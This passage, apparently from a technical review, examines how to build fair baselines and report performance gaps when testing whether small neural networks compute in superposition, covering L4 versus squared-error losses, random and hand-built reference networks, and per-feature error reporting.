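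| Pair-sharing | 0.083 | 0.0125 | 0.0128 |
| Network trained with L4 | about 0.115 (estimated below) | not reported | 0.0018 |

The trained network's value is 0.05 divided by 28. The network still clearly beats every simple solution in the table, but it beats the strongest one by a factor of 7, not 28. The factor of 7 is the one to quote as evidence, because pair-sharing computes only 50 different functions and already accounts for a factor of 4.

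The random network adds nothing to the comparison because it has the same loss as a network that outputs zero, which is twice the loss of the dedicated neurons. A multiple of 56 relative to the random network therefore measures only the difference from outputting zero.

Dedicated neurons are such a weak baseline under L4 loss that far fewer neurons can match them. Suppose two neurons each sum a group of 50 features and send about a fifth of the sum to each of the group's 50 outputs. When one feature is active, their loss is 0.048, slightly lower than that of 50 dedicated neurons, even though they cannot tell the features in a group apart. The result depends on having a single active feature, because at p = 0.02 the sums mix several features and the loss rises above 0.05.

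### Constants matter more

Under squared error, adding a constant to the dropped outputs lowers the loss by less than 1% at p = 0.02. Under L4, a real output bias of about 0.12 would lower the dedicated loss by 37%, to 0.031. The small errors it introduces on the many inactive outputs add very little to the L4 loss, and it reduces the largest errors, which dominate that loss.

Without biases, the offset baseline can only approximate this constant, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found a gain of about 7%. The best uniform weight from all 50 neurons should give about 9% by a similar calculation, so their figure is roughly what this method can achieve. But for a network with output biases, the reference would have to be 0.031 or lower, and a lead of 28 over plain dedicated neurons would shrink to 18 even before accounting for sharing.

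### What the exponent does to a multiple

For a general exponent q and one active feature, dedicated neurons have a loss of 1/(4(q + 1)), and pair-sharing has a loss of 1/(2^q (q + 1)). The loss for dedicated neurons is therefore 2^(q−2) times the loss for pair-sharing.

| Exponent | Dedicated neurons | Pair-sharing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 0.071 | 0.051 | 1.4 |
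| 3 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.0125 | 4 |
| 6 | 0.036 | 0.0022 | 16 |
| 8 | 0.028 | 0.0004 | 64 |

With a loss exponent of 8, a network that only shares its neurons in pairs would beat the dedicated baseline by a factor of 64. Multiples from losses with different exponents therefore can't be compared, and a large one can exaggerate the improvement. Taking the fourth root of an L4 loss gives a typical error size. On that scale, the trained network's errors are 2.3 times smaller than those of dedicated neurons and 1.6 times smaller than those of pair-sharing.

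The table also helps interpret the sweep over exponents. Dedicating and sharing tie at an exponent of exactly 2, with sharing favored above it and dedicating below. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim got the same kind of network with exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8, and conclude that 4 is a representative choice. The sweep does show that they didn't have to search for a special value, but because all five exponents are above 2, they are closer to one result than to five independent ones.

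### How the trained network gets below pair-sharing

The width of the hidden layer still limits the network. Borobia and colleagues prove a lower bound on cross-talk for a linear readout, using only the fact that a matrix built from d neurons has rank at most d. If there are F features and each feature's own output is exact, the squared cross-talk summed over all features is at least F(F − d)/d. For 100 features and 50 neurons, this is 1 per feature. If each output has slope s instead of 1, with the same 100 features and 50 neurons, an active feature with value x must cause squared cross-talk of at least s²x² on average.

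Pair-sharing has s = ½ and puts all of this cross-talk on one output. A superposed network can spread cross-talk with the same total squared error over all 99 other outputs, so that each receives only about s/10 times the active value. Under L4, the spread-out cross-talk adds about s⁴/99 to the loss instead of s⁴.

Cheap cross-talk also allows a stronger response to the active feature. For perfectly even cross-talk and one active feature, the total cost is proportional to

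(1 − s)⁴ + s⁴/99

which is smallest at s = 0.82. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured a slope of about 0.81 in their trained network. The agreement is partly luck, because uneven cross-talk and inputs with several active features would both lower the ideal slope. It does fit their own explanation, which is that the network weakens its outputs to limit leakage between features.

This formula has a minimum loss of about 0.0006 per active feature. This is a limit for networks that treat all features alike and receive one active feature at a time. The trained network's loss of 0.0018 is three times as high, but it includes inputs on which several features interfere. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that the network's weights give each feature a small set of neurons, with little overlap between the sets, which is the kind of arrangement that would keep the loss low in this calculation.

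### The same network under squared error

The slope is enough to estimate the trained network's squared error. When one feature is active with a positive value x, its own output is wrong by (1 − s)x, and the cross-talk adds at least s²x². A negative feature should produce almost no output. Averaging over x gives

L/p ≈ ((1 − s)² + s²)/6

At s = 0.5, this is 0.083, and at s = 0.81, it is 0.115. About 95% of that comes from cross-talk, so plotting each feature's error only on inputs where that feature is positive leaves out nearly all of the network's squared error.

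An independent measurement supports the estimate. Borobia and colleagues trained networks of the same size on the same task and report mean squared errors of 0.00119 after L4 training and 0.00083 after training with squared error. They used feature probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02. The reported errors probably come from p = 0.01, because the second matches the width bound at that probability. If so, the errors per active feature are 0.119 and 0.083. The cross-talk of their L4-trained networks was 2.6% above the theoretical minimum, and including this excess raises the estimate from 0.115 to 0.118.

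The L4-trained network that beats dedicated neurons by a factor of 28 under L4 loss is therefore about 40% worse than they are under squared error. Both comparisons are correct. L4 gives the network's leaks almost no weight. Under squared error, the leaks from one active feature add about two thirds as much error as ignoring that feature would, and the network has such leaks for all 100 features, while the dedicated solution ignores only 50.

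Because of the width bound, no change in training could have given the network a real advantage over the baseline under squared error, so its failure to gain one is not evidence against superposition.

### Is it fair to choose the loss?

In 2025, before this result, a commenter on the post by Jai and colleagues doubted that squared error would produce computation in superposition and suggested three kinds of task that might work better: one with more discrete labels, one with a loss that penalizes outliers more, or one computed in several steps, where the later steps depend on many imprecise intermediate results. The idea of changing the loss in the new experiment came from a comment by Lucius Bushnaq, a co-author of the paper that introduced the compressed-computation model.

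The argument for L4 is that later layers can correct small errors but not large ones. If an active feature produces 0.8 at its own position and 0.08 elsewhere, a later neuron with a suitable threshold can remove the leaks and keep the signal. If the first layer has dropped the feature, no later layer that reads only these outputs can restore it. Hänni and colleagues use this idea in their theory by inserting error-correction layers between the layers that compute, which lets a network keep working in superposition at any depth polynomial in its width. The correction works only while the incoming error on every feature stays below a limit, so a single large error matters more than the average.

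Borobia and colleagues ran a test that comes close to this use. They set a few features to 1, counted an output as active if it exceeded a threshold, and checked whether the network identified exactly the right set. The 50-neuron networks trained with L4 at p = 0.01 succeeded in at least 95% of trials with up to three active features, and in 84% with four. The networks trained with squared error did not reach 95% even with one. Pair-sharing would fail too, because the two outputs of a pair are always equal. The L4 networks therefore do better on a measure that is neither of the two losses. However, the test inputs are easier than the training data, since a feature with a value of 0.3 would produce an output of only about 0.25, below a threshold of one half.

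The objection is that researchers chose the loss because it would produce computation in superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim describe the loss as the change that elicits it. Linda and Phil advise more generally against using squared error in toy models of superposition, and suggest L4 where cross-entropy does not apply. In their own small storage networks with one active feature, L4 kept directions from pointing the same way or opposite ways, because it penalizes positive and negative interference equally. Results from a loss chosen to produce superposition can't show that networks tend toward it when nobody has chosen the loss for that purpose.

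How much the objection matters depends on the claim. L4 is a legitimate choice for showing that gradient descent can find a superposed solution, or for building a network on which to test interpretability methods, which was the original purpose of the compressed-computation model. For those purposes, the baselines only have to use the same loss. The experiment is much weaker evidence about how often superposition arises elsewhere. A larger network is trained with a loss on its final output, not on each intermediate feature. The effective penalty on those features could resemble a square, a fourth power or something else, and this experiment does not show which.

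Discrete labels avoid the need to choose an exponent. In the 2026 post *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, Gibson trained a one-layer ReLU network that receives a weighted sum of vectors for a few randomly chosen tokens. Whatever the weights in the sum, the network must give those tokens equal probability and all others zero. The loss was the KL divergence, which measures the mismatch between two probability distributions. The trained input weights fell into two separate groups of values, which gave each token its own yes/no pattern over the neurons. This resembles a Bloom filter, a data structure that records a set by switching on several positions for each member. The filter counts an item as a member if all its positions are on, so it never misses a member but occasionally counts a non-member as one.

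The trained network made the same kind of mistake. In rare cases, the chosen tokens together covered another token's pattern, and that token received a similar share of the probability. So an ordinary loss for the task can also lead to shared neurons, as L4 does. The result doesn't transfer directly to the 100 ReLUs, because Gibson's network has a skip connection and converts its outputs into probabilities with a softmax. The width bound doesn't cover this output nonlinearity, and the baselines calculated for the ReLU task don't apply either.

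Gibson's result also weakens one part of the argument for L4. The Bloom filter is accurate on most inputs and badly wrong on a few, and Gibson argues that a network can represent many more items if it is allowed rare failures than if its errors must be small on every input. If later computation can tolerate an occasional extra token, L4 may not be the right loss, because it penalizes the largest errors most.

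Neither trained network has a later layer that uses its results, so the argument from later layers is still untested in training. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim list deeper networks, and whether error correction appears in them, as future work. The commenter's third suggestion would test the argument most directly. If a second step needed many of the 100 ReLUs to produce a single answer, researchers could score that answer with squared error without choosing a loss for the intermediate values. They would need new baselines for the combined task, including a linear map and a network that drops half of the features before the second step.

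## Untrained and hand-built networks as references

On the ReLU task, the network trained with the fourth-power loss beats pair-sharing by a factor of 7. This doesn't show how much training contributed, because even a random network can share neurons among functions. An untrained layer with a fitted readout shows how well the network can do without training its first layer. A hand-built superposed network shows what loss a working solution can reach. Both references may share neurons, so a network can compute in superposition without beating either.

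### Computing every pairwise AND by hand

The best-known construction is the AND network of Hänni and colleagues. Each neuron reads a random subset of the bits and has a bias of −1, and the readout for a pair of bits averages the neurons that read both. The network's behavior depends on the number of bits n, the number of neurons m, and the probability q that a neuron reads a given bit.

With 100 bits, 1,000 neurons and q = 0.1, each pair of bits has about ten neurons that read both. The one-neuron-per-pair network would need 4,950 neurons. When exactly two bits are active, the output for their pair is exactly 1. A pair with only one active bit should output 0, but some of its neurons also read the other active bit, so its output averages q, or 0.1. The output for a pair with no active bits averages q², or 0.01.

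If we round these outputs, about one pair is wrong for every four inputs. But the total squared error is nearly 10, compared with 1 for a network that always outputs zero. A hand-built network is therefore a useful reference only under the score it was designed for, here worst-case error.

For a tolerance ε and a fixed number of active bits, a width of order 1/ε², times a power of log n, is provably enough. If the input bits are themselves in superposition, the width grows as √n/ε², again up to logarithmic factors. The construction that chains many such layers, with error correction between them, needs a width of about n^(2/3).

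These results hold for very large n and can't be used directly at toy sizes. The proof sketch uses a width of order log⁸n/ε², which for 100 bits and ε = ¼ is over 3 million if the unstated constant is 1. It also sets q to log²n/√m, which is 0.67 for 100 bits and 1,000 neurons. With three active bits, the average readout would then be 1.34 for a pair with one active bit and 1.67 for a pair with two. Anyone who builds this network as a reference should tune q for the actual size.

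### Random layers already contain the ANDs

Hänni and colleagues also prove that the connections don't need to be designed. They draw every input weight from a normal distribution and set all biases to zero. The readout for bits a and b adds the activations of neurons whose weights on a and b have the same sign, subtracts the activations of neurons whose weights have opposite signs, and multiplies the result by a constant.

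This works because two weights with the same sign have a sum of larger magnitude, and a ReLU has a higher average output when its input varies more. If both bits are active, the same-sign neurons output more on average than the others. If bit b is inactive, its weight has no effect on any neuron, so sorting neurons by its sign splits them at random and the two groups cancel on average. The remaining error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of neurons, up to logarithmic factors.

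With exactly two active bits, the typical error is 4.3/√m, or 0.14 for 1,000 neurons. To keep every output within ¼ of the correct value on every input, a random layer needs roughly 9,000 neurons for 100 bits, which is more than one per pair. For 1,000 bits, it needs roughly 14,000 neurons for 499,500 pairs. Sharing neurons helps only when there are many more pairs than neurons.

The proof assumes inputs of nearly constant length, which here means a fixed number of active bits. A readout that correctly outputs 1 with two active bits averages only 0.72 with three and 0.60 with four. Hänni and colleagues handle a varying number of active bits by adding two layers that equalize the lengths. The one-layer theorem therefore doesn't directly cover an experiment with independent features, where the number of active bits varies.

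The result weakens the evidence from linear probes, which predict a function of the features, such as the AND of two features, from a weighted sum of a layer's activations. A probe that succeeds on a trained network might succeed just as well on one with random weights. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain why Sam Marks could read arbitrary XORs of features from language models. They consider a successful probe weak evidence that a model uses the function, even if the probe's direction explains 80% of the variance. Shi and colleagues draw the same conclusion and ask for evidence that later computation depends on the function. A successful readout of ANDs is evidence of learned computation only if it clearly beats the same probe on a random layer of the same width.

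### When a trained layer can't beat a random one

Under squared error, the comparison with a random layer can be decided before anyone trains a network. Suppose exactly two of 100 bits are active and all 4,950 pairs are equally likely. Each input then has a target of its own, with a single 1 among 4,950 outputs. For any 1,000 neurons with linearly independent responses, the best linear readout without a constant leaves a total squared error of

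1 − 1000/4950 ≈ 0.80

Random neurons, trained neurons and 1,000 dedicated neurons all have exactly this loss. It is far below the hand-built network's loss of nearly 10, but the fitted readout achieves this by shrinking the output for an active pair from 1 to an average of 0.20.

A similar calculation for the 100 ReLUs shows how much the choice of random weights matters. The calculation assumes one active feature, 50 neurons without biases, and the best readout under squared error. Non-negative input weights give the dedicated-neuron loss of 0.0833, as calculated earlier. If positive and negative weights are equally likely, the expected loss is 0.125, because half of what the neurons can represent goes to negative inputs, for which every target is zero.

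A trained network with a loss of 0.0833 is therefore a third better than one random reference and no better than the other. Part of that improvement comes from learning positive input weights, which doesn't require any particular arrangement of shared neurons.

### What training found on the AND task

Newgas tested whether training produces the sparse construction, usually with three active bits and 1,000 neurons. Newgas reweighted the training loss, so the tie under plain squared error doesn't apply. Training also used weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

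Training instead found the dense circuit mentioned earlier, in which every neuron contributes to every output. The input weights of each neuron took only two values, for example 0.1 for about three quarters of the bits and −0.25 for the rest, in no visible pattern. For any two bits, the neurons fall into four classes:

- class A has the positive weight on both bits,
- class B1 has the positive weight on the first bit only,
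- class B2 has the positive weight on the second bit only,
- class C has the negative weight on both.

With a bias of 0.05 and no other active bits, the average outputs of these classes satisfy

a AND b = 4(A + C − B1 − B2)

If both bits are active, class A outputs 0.25 and the others output zero, which gives 1. If only the first is active, A and B1 both output 0.15 and cancel. Other active bits add noise, which the readout reduces by averaging over many neurons.

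The formula adds neurons with matching signs and subtracts neurons with opposite signs, as the readout for a random layer does. Newgas also trained networks with a frozen random first layer, and the fitted readouts followed a similar pattern. Training the first layer as well produced the two-valued weights but lowered the loss only by a constant factor. Newgas therefore offers an alternative reading, that bits stored along sufficiently random directions allow a linear readout of any Boolean function, with some error. The frozen layer is the most informative baseline in the paper because it shows that most of the mechanism doesn't depend on learned input weights.

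Newgas compares the dense circuit with the sparse construction by estimating the variance of their outputs. For m neurons and n bits, of which s are active, the estimated variance is of order s²/m for the dense circuit and s/(√m log²n) for the sparse one, so the dense circuit should be better when s grows more slowly than √m/log²n. Newgas acknowledges that this argument is approximate, and it does not settle the comparison at the size of the experiment. With 1,000 neurons and 100 bits, √m/log²n is about 1.5, below the three active bits in the data, and the sparse construction isn't sparse at that size anyway. A sparse network with a tuned q and a readout fitted to the same loss would be a better test.

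The networks kept the dense circuit even with 4,950 neurons or more, enough for an exact solution with a dedicated neuron for each pair. At that width, shared neurons can't be a sign that the network had too few, and the dedicated solution has a lower error than the trained one. Newgas points out that weight decay favors spreading a computation over many neurons.

### A lower limit on the number of neurons

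Theory can also show that a claim is too good to be true. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024; published at ICLR 2026) proves the lower bound on width mentioned at the start, which applies to networks that can be set to compute any ordered list of N pairwise ANDs.

For networks that make no errors, the proof is a counting argument. Different lists need different weights, so the weights must contain enough bits to distinguish all the lists. There are at least N! lists, because every ordering counts as a separate task, and log₂(N!) grows as N log N. If the network consists of square matrices with a fixed number of bits per weight, the number of neurons must grow at least as √(N log N). A bound of the same order holds if the network is wrong on a fixed fraction of inputs, provided that fraction is below one half.

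A layer with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 neurons and 8-bit weights stores about 8 million bits. Specifying an ordered list of a million ANDs takes at least 18.5 million bits, so there are lists of that length that the layer can't compute under any setting of its weights. This assumes that the input encoding and the readout are the same for every list. If they change with the task, their weights also count toward the bits available.

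The last condition explains why the all-pairs network of Hänni and colleagues can be much narrower than √(N log N) without contradicting the bound. Its inputs and outputs are not in superposition, so the readout is a large rectangular matrix with separate weights for every pair. Adler and Shavit note that an earlier algorithm for this easier setting uses fewer neurons than their lower bound. Newgas's networks are also far from the limit, since they restrict the number of neurons but have a huge readout.

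For the 100 ReLUs, the counting bound excludes very little. Specifying their order takes 525 bits, while a plain network with 50 neurons has 10,000 weights, and one with ten neurons would still have 2,000. The bound is useful for claims about how capacity grows in large networks. In a toy network with a linear readout and squared error, the width bound is a much stricter check.

Adler and Shavit also provide a construction that needs only about √N log N neurons, close to their lower bound. It gives each AND its own random set of neurons, which both input bits activate. Hänni and colleagues instead give each input bit a set of neurons shared by all the ANDs that use that bit. Researchers can also use hand-built solutions like these to decide what weight patterns to look for. According to Shi and colleagues, later work identified the per-output pattern, with a separate set of neurons for each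 output, in small trained networks from the signs of their weights.

### Designed codes for the ReLU task

The closest hand-built reference for the 100 ReLUs comes from Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who derived it from their trained network. In that network, each feature has a codeword, a small set of neurons that fires when the feature is active. Codewords contain 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and every neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. A feature's input weights average 0.34 for neurons in its codeword and −0.02 for the rest.

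They first kept only the list of which neurons belong to which codeword and replaced all 10,000 weights with a rule that has three adjustable numbers:

- a, the input weight from a feature to the neurons in its codeword,
- b, the input weight from a feature to all other neurons,
- c, a multiplier for the readout, which is otherwise the pseudoinverse of the input matrix, the matrix that comes closest to undoing it.

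With these three numbers fitted, the fourth-power loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network. They then replaced the codewords with codes that no network had learned. Some were random and some were regular, meaning that every neuron belonged to the same number of codewords. They also tested versions with connections repeatedly swapped to reduce the overlaps between codewords. The table includes the simple solutions from the previous section for comparison. Each designed code uses five neurons per feature.

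| Solution | Fourth-power loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Output zero | 56 |
| 50 dedicated neurons | 28 |
| Pair-sharing | 7.2 |
| Random code | 1.90 |
| Regular code | 1.67 |
| Random code, overlaps reduced | 1.36 |
| Trained network's own code, three numbers | 1.13 |
| Regular code, overlaps reduced | 1.12 |
| Trained network | 1.00 |

A random code with three fitted numbers closes 97% of the gap between dedicated neurons and the trained network. It closes 85% of the gap when the baseline is pair-sharing instead of dedicated neurons. Training the weights accounts for the remaining factor of 1.9, which makes typical errors about 15% smaller. Most of the advantage therefore comes from giving each feature a few shared neurons and reading them out well, not from which neurons training assigned to each feature.

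Overlaps matter because the fourth-power loss weights the largest errors most heavily. In a random code with five neurons per feature, about 355 of the 4,950 pairs of features share two or more neurons. In a regular code, each neuron belongs to ten codewords, so in principle every pair could share at most one neuron. A regular code with reduced overlaps gave a slightly lower loss than the trained network's own codewords under the same three-number rule, so the learned codewords aren't special.

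None of the designed codes beat the trained network. With the learned codewords, three-number input weights and a pseudoinverse readout, the loss was 1.13 times the trained network's. Fitting every input weight separately lowered this to 1.05, and keeping the three-number weights but training the readout lowered it to 1.06. Without the details that the three numbers leave out, the loss is therefore about 13% higher, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim could explain only part of those details.

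The random code is untrained, but the researchers already knew from the trained network that codewords should be short and that a pseudoinverse would make a good readout. They also compared several codeword lengths. Hänni and colleagues had already proposed sparse random codes for Boolean tasks, so the general idea did not depend on the trained network. The result shows that superposed solutions to this task are easy to construct, but not that a randomly initialized network already contains one.

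### Making a random reference fair

To show what training the first layer added, the reference should keep its first layer frozen at the random values where training starts. Its readout should be trained with the same data, loss and biases as the full network. The report should state that this reference has half as many trainable weights as the full 50-neuron network. For squared error, the best readout has an exact formula. For any loss exponent of 1 or more, fitting the readout is a convex problem with no suboptimal local minima, so a poor result can't be blamed on where the fitting started. The test needs fresh data because readouts can be large. With 1,000 neurons and 4,950 ANDs, the readout has almost 5 million weights to fit.

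The random network of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim is a much weaker reference, since it does no better than outputting zero, and they do not describe how they chose its weights. Their random code is a far better guide to what untrained connections can do. A random layer with a fitted readout would provide a reference between the two, but they do not report one.

If a layer has no biases, multiplying all its input weights by ten changes nothing once the readout is refitted, because the readout weights can shrink by the same factor. With biases, the ratio of weights to biases determines how often the neurons switch on. If the biases are positive and much larger than the weights, every neuron is always on and the layer is linear. For a layer with biases, the scale should therefore match the training run's starting values, or the researcher should tune it on validation data. If the readout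 isn't fitted at all, the reference needs at least one fitted output multiplier. Setting that multiplier to zero gives the loss of a network that always outputs zero, so any reference that does worse has a badly chosen scale.

Shuffling each feature's trained input weights among the neurons and then refitting the readout gives a second random reference, which can separate the effect of the learned weights' values from the effect of their arrangement. Each feature has as many strong and weak weights as before, but its learned codeword is gone. If the shuffled network's loss is close to the trained network's, training mainly found good weight values; if it is much higher, the arrangement matters as well.

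A trained network should be compared with several random draws. If it were no better than another random draw, it would have the lowest loss among itself and k random references with probability 1/(k + 1). That is 17% for five draws, the number Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used for each designed code, and 5% for nineteen. Five draws are enough when the losses differ by a factor of 28, but not when they differ by a few percent. A paper should report the mean, the spread and the best of the random losses. If the trained result is the best of ten runs, it should be compared with the best of ten random draws.

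## Measuring and reporting the gap

Two losses can make a gap look large or small, depending on how a paper combines them. Let L be the trained network's loss, B the baseline's loss, Z the loss from always outputting zero, and L_min the lowest loss that any network of the same kind can reach. Four measures are available:

- absolute difference: B − L
- ratio: B/L, or the same comparison as a percentage reduction, 1 − L/B
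- share of the available distance that the network closes: (B − L)/(B − L_min)
- neuron equivalent, the number of dedicated neurons that would give the same loss: n(1 − L/Z)

The last formula assumes n features of equal importance, so each dedicated neuron lowers the loss by Z/n. If the features differ in importance, one can plot the dedicated baseline's loss against its number of neurons and find where the curve reaches L.

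The table gives all four measures for the two trained networks. The first column uses the clean-label baseline and bound, as if the compressed-computation model's labels had been clean. The squared error of 0.115 is the earlier estimate from the network's slope.

| | Compressed-computation model, squared error | L4-trained network, L4 loss | L4-trained network, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network, L | 0.06 | 0.0018 | 0.115 |
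| 50 dedicated neurons, B | 0.0833 | 0.050 | 0.0833 |
| Difference | 0.023 | 0.048 | −0.032 |
| Ratio | 1.4 | 28 | 0.72 |
| Percentage reduction | 28% | 96% | −38% |
| Share of distance closed | 7,500% | bound unknown | −5,100% |
| Neuron equivalent | 64 | 98 | 31 |

### What each measure hides

The share of 7,500% is impossible, which shows that the clean-label bound doesn't apply to the compressed-computation model. On the model's actual labels, 50 dedicated neurons have a loss of 0.108 and the bound is 0.057, so the network closes about 94% of the distance. This isn't strong evidence of superposition, because almost all of that distance comes from the mixing matrix. On clean labels at p = 0.02, the whole distance is 0.0006, and dividing by it can turn a small error into thousands of percent.

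The neuron equivalent of 64 has the same weakness. It rises to 76 on the mixed labels, where dedicated neurons do worse, but the increase doesn't mean that the network computes more ReLUs.

A neuron equivalent also doesn't show how accuracy is distributed across the network's outputs. Under squared error, it is roughly n times the average share of variance that the outputs explain. A value of 31 could mean 31 perfect outputs and 69 useless ones, or 100 outputs that each explain 31% of their target's variance, as in the L4-trained network. For storage, Shi and colleagues use a stricter count called the packing degree, the number of features per dimension that a decoder can recover to within a stated tolerance. A similar count of the outputs that leave at most 10% of their target's variance unexplained gives 0 for the L4-trained network and 50 for the dedicated solution.

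Under L4 loss, the trained network's neuron equivalent of 98 should be compared with those of the simple solutions rather than with the network's 50 neurons. Pair-sharing also has 50 neurons and reaches 87, and even a linear map of rank 25 reaches 79.

Ratios exaggerate small changes in loss when the loss is near zero. Each dedicated neuron lowers the L4 loss by 0.001, so moving from 98 to 99 neuron equivalents would halve the loss and double the ratio from 25 to 50, but the absolute difference would hardly change.

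Ratios and differences can trend in opposite directions. Borobia and colleagues compared L4-trained networks with untrained ones at four widths, always with twice as many features as neurons. For each network they calculated a frontier, roughly the number of features that can be active at once before at least one feature can no longer be reliably detected by any affine rule (a weighted sum with a threshold).

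| Neurons | Trained minus untrained | Trained divided by untrained |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 100 | 1.59 | 1.36 |
| 200 | 1.80 | 1.29 |
| 400 | 1.60 | 1.18 |

From 50 to 200 neurons, the advantage of training over the baseline grows when measured as a difference in loss but shrinks when measured as a ratio. A paper that reported only one of these measures would hide the other trend. Reporting both losses lets readers calculate either measure.

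### Dividing by the feature probability

Sparse inputs make every raw loss small. The compressed-computation model's loss of 0.06 per active feature is a raw mean squared error of only 0.0006 at p = 0.01. At p = 0.001, a network that always outputs zero would have a raw error below 0.0006.

Dividing by p removes this effect. If exactly s of n features are active in every input, s/n replaces p. When features have different probabilities or ranges, L/Z is a better choice because Z already accounts for these differences.

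Dividing the loss L by p doesn't make all sparsity levels equivalent. Two features interfere only when both are active, so interference contributes to L in proportion to p² and to L/p in proportion to p. Errors from biases, by contrast, contribute more to L/p as p falls. If a network with output biases is wrong by 0.01 on every output when no feature is active, this adds about 0.01 to L/p at p = 0.01, but about 0.1 at p = 0.001.

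### Testing away from the training sparsity

A network's loss at its training sparsity is one point on a curve. Researchers can measure the rest of the curve by freezing the weights and computing L/p at a range of feature probabilities, including the case with exactly one active feature.

This is how Bhagat and colleagues found the two types of solution described earlier. Networks trained on sparse inputs did worse on dense ones, while networks trained on dense inputs had a constant L/p on sparse inputs and a lower L/p on dense ones. The original evaluation had only one point per network, so it could not show the shape of either curve.

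The dedicated solution with an imitated constant reproduces the curve of the networks trained on dense inputs. Suppose we choose its offset for p = 1 and then leave it alone. For 50 neurons and 100 features with clean labels, the loss at any other p is

L/p = 0.0849 − 0.0318p

This is 0.0531 at p = 1 and 0.0846 at p = 0.01. The network does better than the plain dedicated baseline when p is above about 0.05. It does worse at lower p because too few features are active to supply the offset.

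A plot can include both a baseline retuned at each test sparsity and one whose weights stay frozen after tuning at the training sparsity. The retuned baseline shows how well a simple solution can do at each sparsity, while the frozen one shows how well a simple solution generalizes from the training sparsity, which the trained network also has to do.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim report L4 losses for p = 0.02, where the trained network's loss is three times the lower limit calculated earlier for one active feature. Up to two thirds of that loss could therefore come from inputs on which several features interfere. If so, L4 loss per active feature should fall on sparser inputs and rise on denser ones, and at some p the network may stop beating pair-sharing. One could find that point without new training by testing at a range of sparsities.

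### Errors for each feature

Reporting each feature's error separately shows whether a network computes every function roughly or half of them exactly. As before, the coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation of these errors divided by their mean. We divide by the mean because the average error differs greatly between loss exponents. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found CVs between 0.028 and 0.046 for exponents from 2.5 to 8, against 0.999 for squared error. When they tested other sizes, the CV rose to 0.20 with an embedding of only 50 dimensions and was 0.06 with 1,000 features, 500 neurons and a 500-dimensional embedding. They call these results indications of superposition, not confirmations, because they did not examine the weights of those networks.

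That caution is justified because error can be even across features without being low. A network that always outputs zero has an error of 1/3 on each feature when that feature is positive, so its CV is exactly zero, the same as pair-sharing's and lower than any trained network's. Borobia and colleagues give the same warning about feature directions. If a layer holds several identical copies of a set of perpendicular directions, its cross-talk is perfectly even and at the theoretical minimum, yet no readout can separate features that share a direction. The pair-sharing baseline's input matrix is the case with two copies.

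The CV is also sensitive to outliers. Suppose a network has an error of 0.014 on 99 features and drops the last one. Its CV is about 1.8, nearly twice that of a network that drops half its features.

The CV can also respond to the wrong part of the distribution. Borobia and colleagues studied lists of feature directions extracted from the language model Pythia-160M. They calculated each direction's leverage, which measures how hard that direction is to reproduce from the others. As the lists grew from 5.3 to 85.3 times the number of dimensions, the CV of the leverage rose from 0.28 to 0.47. But the cross-talk stayed near 1.07 times its minimum, because it depends mostly on the directions with the lowest leverage. Plotting all the errors in sorted order avoids these problems and, for 100 features, takes no more space than a histogram.

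### Errors on inactive outputs

The per-feature errors behind the published CVs leave out cross-talk, because they come only from inputs on which the feature is positive.

For each output, let A be the mean squared error when its feature is positive, N the error when the feature is negative, and I the error when the feature is inactive. The full loss per active feature is

L/p = A/2 + N/2 + I(1 − p)/p

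with each term averaged over the features. At p = 0.02, the factor in front of I is 49, and at p = 0.01 it is 99. Tiny errors on inactive outputs can therefore dominate the total.

The table gives the three errors at p = 0.02. The values for the L4-trained network are estimates from its slope of 0.81, assuming that cross-talk is at the theoretical minimum and that active features do not interact in any other way.

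| Solution | Positive, A | Negative, N | Inactive, I | L/p | CV of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output zero | 0.333 | 0 | 0 | 0.167 | 0 |
| 50 dedicated neurons | 0.167 | 0 | 0 | 0.083 | 1 |
| Pair-sharing | 0.084 | 0.0002 | 0.0008 | 0.083 | 0 |
| L4-trained network | 0.014 | 0.002 | 0.0022 | 0.115 | 0.03 |

The estimate of 0.014 fits Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's plot of the error for each feature. The L4-trained network's errors form a narrow band far below the line at 1/3, which marks the error of a network that does nothing. On that scale, the L4-trained network's error is about one-twelfth of the dedicated solution's average, although the L4-trained network has a higher total squared error.

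The typical error on an inactive output is only about 0.05. Whether that matters depends on what reads the outputs, so a paper should report A, N and I separately, along with the total.

### Sampling error and seeds

Sparse tasks need large test sets. For 50 dedicated neurons at p = 0.01, the standard error of L/p is 0.22/√T for T test inputs. One batch of 2,048 inputs, the batch size Bhagat and colleagues used in training, gives a standard error of 0.005. That is small enough to distinguish 0.06 from 0.083, but 16 times the distance between the dedicated baseline and the width bound. A million test inputs reduce the standard error to 0.0002. Testing the network and the baseline on the same inputs also makes their difference more precise, because some of the noise from rare features cancels.

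Measuring how much the result varies between training runs requires several seeds, not just a larger test set. If the losses are roughly normally distributed across seeds with standard deviation d, the 95% confidence interval for their mean extends about 2.5d to each side with three seeds, 1.2d with five, 0.7d with ten and 0.5d with twenty.

The unit of replication should be the training run. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim pool the errors of 100 features over 10 seeds in their plot, which gives 1,000 values for each exponent but only 10 independent networks. Their report on the CV is more informative, since it states that the CV varies by at most 0.003 across seeds. They give no spread for their multiples of 28 and 26. The omission hardly matters for gaps this large, but it would matter for the multiples of 1.12 and 1.13 between their best designed code and the three-number version of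 the learned one.

Ties can also mislead, because both decoders may have failed or the measure may be too coarse to separate them. Borobia and colleagues compared each network's own readout with a fitted affine probe by counting how many features could be active with the decoder still identifying the exact set in 95% of trials. The two tied in 103 of 120 trained networks, but 60 of those networks were trained with squared error, and both decoders scored zero on them. At the smallest width, where this count mostly produced ties, the area under the whole recovery curve showed a small advantage for the network's readout in 19 of 20 seeds.

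### Tuning the baseline as hard as the network

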